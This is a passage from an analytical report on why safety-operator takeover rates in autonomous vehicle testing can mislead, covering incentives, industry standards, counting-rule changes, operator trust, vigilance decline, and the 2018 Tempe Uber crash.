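The driver in this account had in effect narrowed the definition of a warranted takeover to exclude mistakes on an empty road but still include danger to other people. Nothing suggests that anyone rewrote the takeover policy, so an analyst who read only the policy might have found no change. For this reason, the questions above include who sees the number, and it is worth riding in the vehicle as well as reading about it.

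The account is limited as evidence because it gives no figures for the improvement, the distance driven or the number of drivers involved, and it refers to "the safety driver" in the singular. Starsky also had a reason to tell the story, since it was arguing that investors should pay less attention to miles per disengagement. But the story is embarrassing to the company, which makes it somewhat more credible, and a loyal employee who had seen the status board could be expected to behave as it describes.

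Afterwards, Starsky reconsidered its measures and changed how it explained them to investors. It thought miles per disengagement might still help compare software versions on similar runs, but it was more likely to use direct measures, such as how well the truck kept to the centre of its lane. Lane position depends much less on when the operator decides to act.

A target does not always improve the takeover rate. Uber was struggling to meet its internal goal of 13 miles per intervention before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Business Insider. Employees were also anxious to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for April. If the drivers knew about the goal, they had a reason to intervene less often, yet miles per intervention stayed low.

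The pressure may have fallen mainly on the engineers, or the drivers may have held back from taking over and the number would otherwise have been worse. Uber spokesman Matt Kallman told the newspaper that safety was the company's primary concern at every step, Inverse reported. A target is a good reason to examine the drives themselves, but it doesn't prove that anyone's threshold for taking over changed.

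Some incentives lower the threshold for taking over. An operator who expects to be blamed for a crash has good reason to act early, whatever the status board shows. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies and found that the drivers' responsibility was ambiguous. Two companies with the same written policy could therefore have different takeover rates because only one supports its drivers after a crash.

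### What professional guidance asks for

The professional guidance covers training in some detail but leaves companies to decide when an operator should take over. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's practice for test drivers starts with basic driver training, followed by classroom lessons on the automated system, closed-course work and then supervised driving on public roads. Trainees must pass written and practical tests before they move on. The practice is voluntary, and Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit contributed to it.

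It does contain numbers. Operators should have held a licence for at least three years, the baseline for breaks is 15 minutes every two hours, and companies should review their training at least once a year. For takeovers, there is only a general direction. Operators should expect the system to fail and should learn to take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition". That favours a low threshold, but two companies could both follow it and still disagree about when a condition becomes potentially unsafe. (A newer document, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), deals with remote assistants instead of test drivers.)

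The engineering body SAE International has its own standard, J3018. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), incorporates material from the consortium's practice. In its summary of the standard, SAE International asks managers to explain their organisation's own rules about testing and documentation, and recommends pairing novices with experienced testers to learn "the appropriate reactions in various situations". The summary gives no figure for when to react, so what counts as appropriate depends on the experienced tester.

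In Britain, the relevant guide to selecting, training and monitoring operators is PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, from BSI, the national standards body. BSI's separate vocabulary for automated vehicles (2022) defines "abort criteria" as conditions, identified through risk assessment, in which testers must switch off the automated driving system or not switch it on. The definition doesn't include a number, though a company might well put one in its own criteria. BSI has updated its companion specification for trials as a whole, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), so a British company should be able to show which edition its risk assessment follows.

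California's law is no more specific. Under the 2026 rules, a test driver must be able to take over immediately whenever traffic safety requires it, as the DMV explains in its statement of reasons.

It would be hard to choose one number for all vehicles, because two seconds before impact is plenty for a shuttle moving at walking pace but too late for a loaded truck at motorway speed. A company could still write down a number for each vehicle and speed, and an analyst should ask whether it has. Bernal's white line sounds dangerous, but it is at least a rule that an outsider can check.

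### Whether good training removes the problem

Thorough training can make operators within one company more interchangeable, but not enough for their takeover rates to be taken at face value. If every operator has the same training and the policy on when to take over stays fixed, a comparison between last month's software and this month's is much more reliable than it would be with untrained operators.

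Training can leave the gap between companies as wide as before. Suppose one company trains all its operators to a criterion of 1.5, another trains all of its operators to 2.5, and the operators apply those criteria exactly. If both companies test the earlier example vehicle, the first will record 14.7 takeovers per 1,000 miles and the second 1.9, a nearly eightfold difference even though the vehicles are identical.

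When operators within each company vary little, a difference in takeover rates between two companies looks more convincing, because a statistical test will show that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. That result is correct, but the test cannot show whether the difference comes from the vehicles or from how each company trains its operators.

Training probably doesn't make operators within a company fully alike either. Chu and colleagues found tensions between what companies wanted and what individual drivers tended to do when control passed between driver and vehicle. The drivers also preferred practice to theory, and learning from colleagues to formal lessons. A syllabus may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold at which operators take over, particularly if recruits spend their first weeks beside a colleague who uses a different one. Eleven of the 26 drivers had worked for more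 than one company, and presumably took some habits from one to the next.

### How a change of policy appears in the data

When managers change the takeover policy during a test programme, the rate usually jumps to a new level on the day operators hear about it. Suppose the example vehicle drives 2,000 miles a week and, at the start of the ninth week, managers tell operators to wait a little longer, which moves their criterion from 1.5 to 2. Takeovers fall from about 29 a week to about 11 and stay there. If no software was released then, the policy change is a likely cause.

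To look for such a step, the analyst plots takeovers per mile by week and marks the date of every software release, policy revision, briefing, change of route and change of crew, including crew size. Operator-initiated takeovers and hand-backs by the software need separate lines. The likely patterns differ by cause:

| What changed | Shape in the takeover rate | Where it appears | Hand-backs by the software |
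|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Step at the release | Vehicles with the new version | Often change as well |
| Takeover policy | Step at the briefing | Crews who received the briefing, on any version | Level or slightly higher |
| Incentive | Drift over days or weeks | Operators who know about it | Level or slightly higher |
| Counting rule | Step, sometimes enormous | Published figures, but not the raw logs | Change if the rule covers them |

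Hand-backs can rise when operators become more patient, because some situations they would once have ended early now last long enough for the software to hand back control. Incentives are the hardest cause to spot on a chart. At Starsky, the takeover figures improved over several weeks, as they would have with steady engineering progress.

If the takeover rate changes abruptly at a software release, the cause may be what operators were told about the release rather than the software. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends briefing crews on each update and on the system's known limitations before they drive. This is sensible for safety, but it changes the operators' expectations at the same time as the car. Crews who hear that engineers have fixed the problem with roundabouts will probably wait longer before taking over at one. A warning that the new version is untried would make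 them take over sooner. The consortium also advises companies to document changes to procedures and training, so a company that follows its advice should have the dates and the wording.

A change in counting rules can greatly change the reported rate, as Apple's figures show. From April 2017 to June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles with 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or about three events per mile. From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of traffic rules. It then counted 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, which is a rate about 6,200 times lower.

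MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compares one takeover every 1.1 miles with one every 2,005, but the 1.1 figure also includes miles driven after the change. Apple's drivers may have behaved exactly as before. But its cars were also covering more than six times as many miles per month, so the routes or crews may have changed too, and the published totals aren't enough to tell.

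California's switch away from disengagement reports will cause a similar break. According to the California DMV, companies now report a takeover only when the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. This leaves out most precautionary takeovers. But if an operator sees a fault and lets the vehicle carry on, as Starsky's driver did, there is still no takeover to report.

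## Checking whether operators' trust changed during the test period

A change in operators' trust usually leaves no written record, unlike a new takeover policy or bonus scheme, which leaves a dated document. Trust here means how far an operator expects the machine to cope without help. It tends to rise over uneventful miles and fall after visible failures. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may also make people worse at monitoring.

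An operator's trust can keep growing even when the software doesn't change. An operator who lets the car approach a parked van and sees it stop has a reason to wait slightly longer next time, while one who brakes for every parked van doesn't find out whether the car would have stopped. Chance also plays a part, because some operators meet fewer hazards than others. Operators of the invented vehicle in the earlier examples meet a hazard every five days on average, but if hazards arrive at random, about one operator in seven will go ten days without meeting any.

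Suppose the operators' criterion gradually rises from 2 to 2.3 over six months while the software stays the same. The takeover rate falls from 5.55 to 2.9 per 1,000 miles, and missed hazards rise from 1.0 to 1.24. A company that compared the first month with the last would see takeovers fall by 48 percent, although the vehicle had not improved and the operators were missing more hazards.

Before-and-after comparisons inside one company are especially prone to this bias, because the same people often supervise both versions and the new version always comes second. A visible failure can bias the comparison the other way. If a car nearly hits a cyclist the week before a new release, operators are nervous when they start testing the new version and take over more often, which makes it look worse than it is.

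Some growth in trust is justified, because an operator's ideal threshold for taking over rises as hazards become rarer. Evidence that trust grew therefore doesn't rule out that the machine also improved.

### Trust as an explanation for California's early figures

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) was an early attempt to detect operators' trust in public data. It used the reports that companies filed in California for September 2014 to November 2015, which covered 460,097 autonomous miles, 92 percent of them Google's. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated automatic disengagements, which the software started, from manual ones, which the driver started. For these two companies, the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements per mile had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.82 for cumulative rates, which average everything up to each month.

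Dixit and colleagues attribute the correlation mainly to trust. On their account, drivers who have seen the car disengage on its own more often trust it less, so they take over more often themselves.

Changes in the software or the roads could produce the same correlation even if no driver's threshold for taking over changed. Immature software often disengages on its own and also makes many mistakes that drivers notice, so the rates of automatic disengagements and driver takeovers would both start high and fall as engineers fixed the faults. A month on harder roads would raise both rates. The reports also don't identify individual drivers, so nobody can check whether the drivers who experienced the most automatic disengagements then took over more often.

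There is also a problem with the calculation. Dixit and colleagues appear to have combined both companies' months in a single coefficient, and the companies were very far apart. On their figures, Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz 980. Two groups that differ this much on both measures will show a correlation when combined, even if there is none within either group. For two groups of equal size whose averages lie k standard deviations apart on both measures, with no relationship inside either group, the combined correlation is

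k² ÷ (k² + 4)

A gap of 3.3 standard deviations between companies is enough to produce a coefficient of 0.73. Calculating a separate coefficient for each company would have avoided this problem. The cumulative figure of 0.82 adds little because each month's average includes all the earlier months, which smooths out the noise and makes any shared trend look stronger.

Google reported manual disengagements only when safe operation had required them, which would have removed most precautionary takeovers from its count. This is another reason to doubt the case for trust made by Dixit and colleagues, who treat Google's simulator results as further evidence. Google replayed its 69 reported manual disengagements and found that 13 would have ended in a collision, while the other 56 were safety-critical in some other way.

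A higher threshold for taking over mainly reduces precautionary takeovers, so Google's filtered count was a poor measure of operators' trust, and changes in it probably had more to do with the car.

Later California data are no clearer. If automatic disengagements undermine trust, fewer of them should lead to fewer manual ones. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an article from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes an analysis of the 2014–2019 reports. Automatic disengagements decreased with experience, but manual ones rose slightly. The article suggests that confidence in the technology may have stagnated or fallen, or that drivers may have come to understand the system's limits better.

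The literature review in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites a study by Boggs and colleagues, which found that automatic disengagements became more common month by month. That study and DEKRA's analysis disagree on who starts most disengagements. Drivers started 25 percent of them in Boggs's sample and more than 80 percent by DEKRA's account. Differences in which companies and years each analysis included could explain much of the disagreement, so neither analysis's trend is a reliable sign of how drivers felt.

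### Reaction times after an alarm

Dixit and colleagues also looked for signs of trust in drivers' reaction times. California defined reaction time as the time from the car alerting the driver to a failure until the driver took manual control. Google supplied 165 usable times for system failures and Mercedes-Benz 487, and the average was about 0.83 seconds at both companies. Reaction times rose with the miles each company had accumulated, with a correlation of 0.122 at Mercedes-Benz and 0.161 at Google.

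Both correlations are statistically significant but weak. Accumulated miles account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in reaction times at Mercedes-Benz and 2.6 percent at Google. Given the spread of reaction times at each company, an increase in mileage from one standard deviation below average to one above would add roughly a fifth of a second. The miles are the company's total, not the individual driver's, so a driver hired in the last month of testing counts as highly experienced.

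Even a strong correlation would be little evidence about the takeover threshold, which concerns when a driver acts without being told to. An alarm sounds only after the software has determined that the driver must act. A driver who responds instantly to alarms may still let the car get very close to a cyclist when no alarm sounds. Slower responses to alarms also don't directly lower the takeover rate, because the log records a hand-back whether the driver needs half a second or two seconds.

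Banerjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with an extra year of reports and found similar correlations, 0.19 for Waymo (Google's project under its later name) and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz. They interpreted the increase as declining alertness. Their data overlap heavily with those of Dixit and colleagues, so their result does not independently confirm the earlier one. Reaction time alone also cannot distinguish trust from inattention, because a trusting driver sees the problem and waits, while an inattentive one may not see it.

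Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi examined takeover times from the 2014–2017 reports and discussed how to detect effects of trust and experience. They give correlations, apparently for these effects, of −0.071 for Waymo and 0.298 for Mercedes-Benz, neither statistically significant. The degrees of freedom imply only 23 data points for Waymo and 15 for Mercedes-Benz, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.41 for Waymo or 0.51 for Mercedes-Benz to be significant. The analysis could easily have missed an effect as small as the one the other two studies found.

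Nobody can extend this work with newer public data, because California required reaction times only in early versions of its annual report (*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, 2019). An analyst who wants reaction times from a current test has to ask the company for its logs.

### Experiments in which the machine stays the same

Researchers can give every driver in an experiment the same machine and the same hazard, so differences in when they act must come from the drivers. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The lead vehicle then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

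In two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, the test car did nothing to avoid the object. Twenty-one of them (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and the researchers had told them about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act.

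Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the recordings of the same 76 drivers to time their responses. Each driver had rated, after the recorded drive, how far they trusted the automation to handle the situation, from 1 to 7.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise, median time before reaching the object | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
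| Start of steering, median time before reaching the object | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |

(The remaining four drivers gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and none of them crashed.)

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later. At the test's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. This suggests a higher threshold for intervening more than a failure to look. Attention may still have played some part, because high-trust drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't. That difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

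The study's main weakness is that drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a stationary car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation, so the crash could have influenced the rating. Every driver had supervised for the same length of time, half an hour, so the study compares more and less trusting people and doesn't measure how one person's trust changes over time. The participants were Volvo employees, and recruitment excluded test drivers, so the crash rate shouldn't be applied to professional safety operators.

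*Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite case, in which the car handles the hazard by itself. Its 36 participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving and two levels of automation, which an experimenter simulated by driving from the back seat. On a test track, the car then braked or swerved at a moderate 0.3 g to avoid a cardboard box. Of the 34 participants with usable video, 22 were looking ahead just before the manoeuvre, 11 reached for the steering wheel and 2 took over.

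Every takeover in this experiment would have been precautionary, so a rate of 2 in 34 suggests a high threshold for taking over. The researchers concluded that a couple of hours had been enough for most people to trust the system. However, they did not measure trust, and they had no comparison group with less experience. They had also told participants that they did not have to watch the road in this mode, and that the person in the back could take control if necessary. Those instructions might have kept takeovers just as rare after only five minutes with the system.

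Britten and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which the car braked hard by itself. Between 16 and 26 percent of drivers intervened, and those with less trust were more likely to do so.

Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 people in a simulator and varied how long the automation ran before it failed with a warning. Longer periods did not lead to worse control afterwards. Drivers were again responding to an alarm, within a single session, so this is weak evidence about months of supervision. Interviews alone may be misleading, because drivers drifted out of their lane in 69 percent of cases, yet all but one described their takeover as successful.

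Together, the experiments make it plausible that trusting operators act later. They don't establish how fast a professional operator's threshold for taking over rises over weeks of testing, which someone would need to know to correct a takeover rate.

### A learning curve with two possible causes

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) is a useful example for interpreting takeover rates because the safety drivers were supervising human drivers. It covers training drives by the company Vay, where Hans works. Remote drivers in a control centre drove cars around Las Vegas by video, while a safety driver in each car could take over with the pedals or the steering wheel. Over 16 months, 25 remote drivers covered 14,292 km, and the analysis includes 183 takeovers.

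Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over each remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy interpret this as learning. The largest category consists of failures to react in time to other road users or obstacles. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

| Remote driver's experience | Distance driven | Takeovers in this category | Per 1,000 km | Remote drivers contributing |
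|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 km | 4,133 km | 49 | 11.9 | 25 |
| 200–500 km | 5,494 km | 15 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 500–800 km | 4,665 km | 5 | 1.1 | 16 |

The rate per kilometre falls by a factor of 11. Experienced drivers also went faster, so they spent less time on each kilometre, but the rate per hour still falls by a factor of about 8.5. Some of the decline may be due to the group shrinking. If the nine remote drivers who never reached the last stage were weaker than the rest, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything.

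Hans and Adamy reviewed video and counted only the takeovers they blamed on the remote driver. This excludes cases in which the safety driver was reacting to another road user or a technical fault. It doesn't show that each takeover was necessary, and they say they can't tell whether the remote driver's mistakes would have led to danger.

The safety drivers may also have come to trust the remote drivers, though nothing in the study shows that they did. A safety driver who has spent 400 km with the same person might let small mistakes pass that would have prompted a takeover on the first day. The takeover rate would then fall along the same curve.

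Some details that seem to favour learning also fit this explanation. In about a third of the lane departures by the least experienced group, the remote driver had not reacted appropriately, compared with one case in the middle group. The remote drivers may have improved, or the safety drivers may have given them more time to correct themselves.

To rule out growing trust, an analyst would need to know:

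- which safety driver was in the car on each trip, and how far that person had already travelled with the same remote driver;
- whether the safety driver knew how experienced the remote driver was;
- how much time and distance remained at each takeover;
- how many similar mistakes passed without a takeover, as judged from video by reviewers who don't know the remote driver's experience.

The first item would allow a simple check. If a safety driver who had never met the remote driver took over as rarely after 400 km as one who knew the remote driver, trust in that particular person could not explain the fall in takeovers. Learning probably explains much of it. For the invented vehicle, trust alone could cause an elevenfold drop only if the criterion rose from 1 to about 2.3, which is a very large change. A smaller change in trust could still have made the learning curve look steeper than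 it was.

### Telling trust from a better machine

Growing trust and better software can both reduce takeovers, but growing trust also makes operators step in later. In the earlier example of 100 approaches to a parked van, the operator who acts at four seconds takes over every time, because the software doesn't brake until three. If engineers change the software to brake at four and a half seconds, that operator takes over only on the one approach where the software fails to detect the van, still with four seconds left. If the software stays the same and the operator learns to wait until two seconds remain, there is also only one takeover, but the safety margin is half as long.

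For operator-initiated takeovers, an analyst should therefore plot the delay between the first sign of trouble and the takeover over the test period, along with the safety margin, meaning the time or distance left before a collision. Longer delays and smaller margins in the same kind of situation suggest that operators have become more willing to wait. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, shows that margins can reveal such differences. Drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time to collision, when supervising automation than when driving themselves.

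Better software can also shrink the average margin. Once engineers have fixed the slow, obvious problems, the remaining takeovers may involve pedestrians who step out suddenly, leaving even a cautious operator little time. The analyst should therefore compare margins only between similar situations at similar speeds. If margins vary with a standard deviation of one second, the analyst needs about 63 takeovers in each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-second change. The real requirement is higher because takeovers cluster by operator and by drive.

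Takeover rates after incidents provide another clue. If operators have grown more trusting, a crash or near miss should make them more cautious for a while. In the six-month example, a scare that moved the criterion from 2.3 back to 2 would nearly double the takeover rate immediately, with no change in the software. The rate would then fall again as uneventful miles accumulated. This pattern suggests that operators' criteria can move and gives a rough idea of how far.

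Companies often respond to an incident by changing routes, instructions or software, and any of these could cause the same jump in the takeover rate. The analyst should first check the dates of those changes. The analyst can also compare operators who had heard about the incident with any who had not, although news of a crash probably reaches everyone within a day.

The most useful comparison is between new and veteran operators who supervise the same software on the same routes. Suppose newcomers to the invented vehicle have a criterion of 1.5 and veterans have a criterion of 2. A company starts testing in January with new operators, who are veterans by July, and hires a second group of newcomers that month. The takeovers per 1,000 miles would be:

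| What happened to the software | January, original operators | July, same operators | July, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14.7 | 5.6 | 14.7 |
| Hazards and harmless worrying situations both halved | 14.7 | 2.8 | 7.4 |

If the same operators are followed from January to July, unchanged software looks 62 percent better. Comparing operators who were new in January with operators who were new in July gives the right answer in both rows, because the two groups are equally inexperienced.

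Real newcomers differ depending on when they join. Those who join in July may learn from trusting colleagues, or may have heard that the car is now very good, and so start with a higher threshold for taking over than the first group had. Veterans may also take over less because their sensitivity has improved, as they have learned to recognise which situations are harmless. The novices' earlier interventions in the robot study by Jiang and colleagues could likewise reflect knowledge as well as trust. Safety margins and missed hazards help separate the two explanations. Veterans who have become more skilled should still act in time when a hazard is real, while those who have only become more trusting will tend to act late or not at all.

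## Checking for fatigue and lapses of attention

An operator's attention can fade within a single shift, whereas trust usually changes over weeks. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fatigue caused by poor sleep from fatigue caused by the task itself. Long, monotonous supervision of a machine that rarely fails can make even a well-rested person less alert, and an operator who has also slept badly has both kinds of fatigue at once.

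Fatigue can set in quickly when a car drives itself. For *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), researchers put 20 people in a simulated self-driving car in the afternoon. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes if people had nothing else to do. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) also reports brain recordings from a test track, which showed more pronounced fatigue and underload in conditionally automated driving, where the car drives but may prompt the driver to take over.

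### How a long watch changes the takeover rate

Over a long watch, people detect fewer of the occasional targets they are looking for, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a safety operator, it could come from a higher criterion, lower sensitivity, or lapses, which are periods when the operator is looking away, dozing or thinking about something else and would not react to anything.

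Suppose an operator of the invented vehicle from the earlier examples looks away a third of the time. If situations are brief and just as likely to arise while the operator is looking away, a third of both the warranted and the precautionary takeovers disappear. The last row of the table shows an operator who never looks away but has a slightly higher criterion. All figures are per 1,000 miles.

| Operator | Warranted takeovers | Precautionary takeovers | All takeovers | Missed hazards |
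|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watching, criterion 2 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 5.55 | 1.00 |
| Looking away a third of the time, criterion 2 | 0.67 | 3.03 | 3.70 | 1.33 |
| Always watching, criterion 2.19 | 0.85 | 2.85 | 3.70 | 1.15 |

The vehicle is no better in either of the lower rows, but miles per takeover rise from 180 to 270, which a company could easily report as a 50 percent improvement. The operator who looks away misses a third more hazards than before. For the same fall in takeovers, lapses do more harm than a higher criterion because they make an operator as likely to miss an obvious hazard as a doubtful one.

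Real operators probably look away more when the road is quiet, which would make the effect smaller. Some situations also last long enough for an operator who has looked away to look up and take over late.

Lapses are easy to mistake for changes in sensitivity or criterion. The operator who looks away acts on 33 percent of hazards and 1.5 percent of harmless situations. The usual formula then gives a sensitivity of 1.7 and a criterion of 2.2, although both are still 2 whenever the operator is watching. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, give the same warning about laboratory data.

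### Laboratory evidence on the decline

In the first major laboratory studies of sustained attention, which Norman Mackworth published in 1948, performance clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to lower sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate describe seemed to support the sensitivity explanation, because sensitivity fell by an average effect size of 0.71 across 138 experimental conditions. However, many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the false-alarm rate can then barely fall, so a stricter criterion mainly lowers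 the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

Newer experiments avoid much of this problem by varying how obvious the target is and plotting how often people respond at each level. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people start to miss even the most obvious targets.

Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) used this method in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* to compare the first and last four minutes of a watch. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task. Changes in criterion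 and lapse rate again explained the decline, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found a drop in sensitivity.

*Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, supports the same conclusion. So does a later experiment, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). These studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

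Not every recent result agrees. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that measured sensitivity fell sharply during an 18-minute task (effect size 1.09), but less among people who received feedback (0.40). The researchers calculated sensitivity from hit and false-alarm rates, so lapses may account for some of the fall. *Advances in vigilance research*, a review by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), concludes that no single theory explains the vigilance decrement.

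Lapses of attention and a stricter criterion for taking over both reduce the number of takeovers, so a long shift will probably produce fewer takeovers and more missed hazards. The size of the effect in road tests is unknown, because the laboratory tasks use simple shapes on a screen and often last less than half an hour.

### Rare hazards

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as with the road hazards mentioned earlier. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. Klein and Feltmate report that hit and false-alarm rates both rose as targets became more common, as they would with a more lenient criterion.

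Baggage screening shows a similar pattern. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people respond less readily when 2 percent of images contain a target than when 50 percent do, detecting a smaller share of the targets and raising fewer false alarms. They also search less thoroughly, looking at fewer objects in each image and deciding sooner that nothing is there.

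The effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and researchers have found it hard to reduce (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews the attempts). In the invented vehicle's 1,000 miles, 2 of 202 worrying situations are hazards, or about 1 percent. Hazards are therefore rarer than in either of the experiments above, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that the effect tends to grow at very low rates.

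Improving the software can therefore make operators supervise it less well. Suppose an update halves both the hazards and the harmless worrying situations, and the quieter ride leads operators to look away a third of the time, up from 10 percent. Takeovers fall by 63 percent, from 5.0 to 1.85 per 1,000 miles, while missed hazards fall by only 39 percent. Favaro and colleagues raise a related concern about industry guidance that test drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training, because a more capable system leaves the driver with less to do.

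### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail how the operator missed the hazard.

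Video from a cabin camera shows that the operator spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash and about 23 minutes before it. Nothing went wrong that time, so a takeover log would not record it.

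The operator looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 1 second before it. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly and sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

Earlier in the trip, the software had signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Her response to that alert gave little evidence of how well she was watching the road.

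Until the autumn of 2017, Uber used two people in each car, the second of whom sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise used two safety drivers at the time of the NTSB report, according to Fortune (2019).

Uber's supervisors could check the cabin video but rarely did, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

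The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Fatigue was not a factor, as the operator had had time for seven hours' sleep. Shorter shifts would probably not have helped, since she had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

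When an operator misses a hazard, the record normally shows no takeover. This case was an exception because the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which disengaged the system. If the pedestrian had walked a little faster and cleared the lane while the operator was still looking down, there would have been no crash or takeover, and the trip would have counted as a success for the software.

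We can't tell from one crash how much inattention lowered Uber's takeover rate. We would need takeovers and miles for one-person and two-person crews, along with video from randomly chosen shifts. Supervisors mostly looked where they already suspected a problem, so the 18 violations can't be used to estimate how common phone use was. Uber expected operators to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent, so its policy could have lowered the number of takeovers even among attentive operators.

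### What companies do about fatigue

Waymo's programme grew out of a trial in 2012 and 2013, in which Google employees supervised an early system on freeways after two hours of training. Some fell asleep at the wheel. Favaro and colleagues report that incautious behaviour occurred in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11 percent of those shorter than 15 minutes.

Longer sessions also give people more time to do something incautious. If the short sessions lasted 10 minutes and the long ones an hour, a constant risk per minute would produce incautious behaviour in about 50 percent of long sessions, given 11 percent of short ones. The trial therefore suggests that behaviour worsened over a session, but probably by much less than the sixfold difference implies. The participants were also not professional operators.

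Both Waymo and Uber have described measures that an analyst can ask other companies about:

- **Shift limits and breaks.** Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited operators to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2. Waymo's framework gives no limit in hours. It provides for extra breaks when an operator reports or shows fatigue, and for moving start times later from one day to the next rather than earlier.
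- **Cabin cameras.** Waymo recommends software that tracks the operator's eyes and head, together with people who watch the video remotely and rate drowsiness on a five-level scale. Eyes that stay closed for two seconds or more indicate that someone is very drowsy. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and that send a report to a supervisor.
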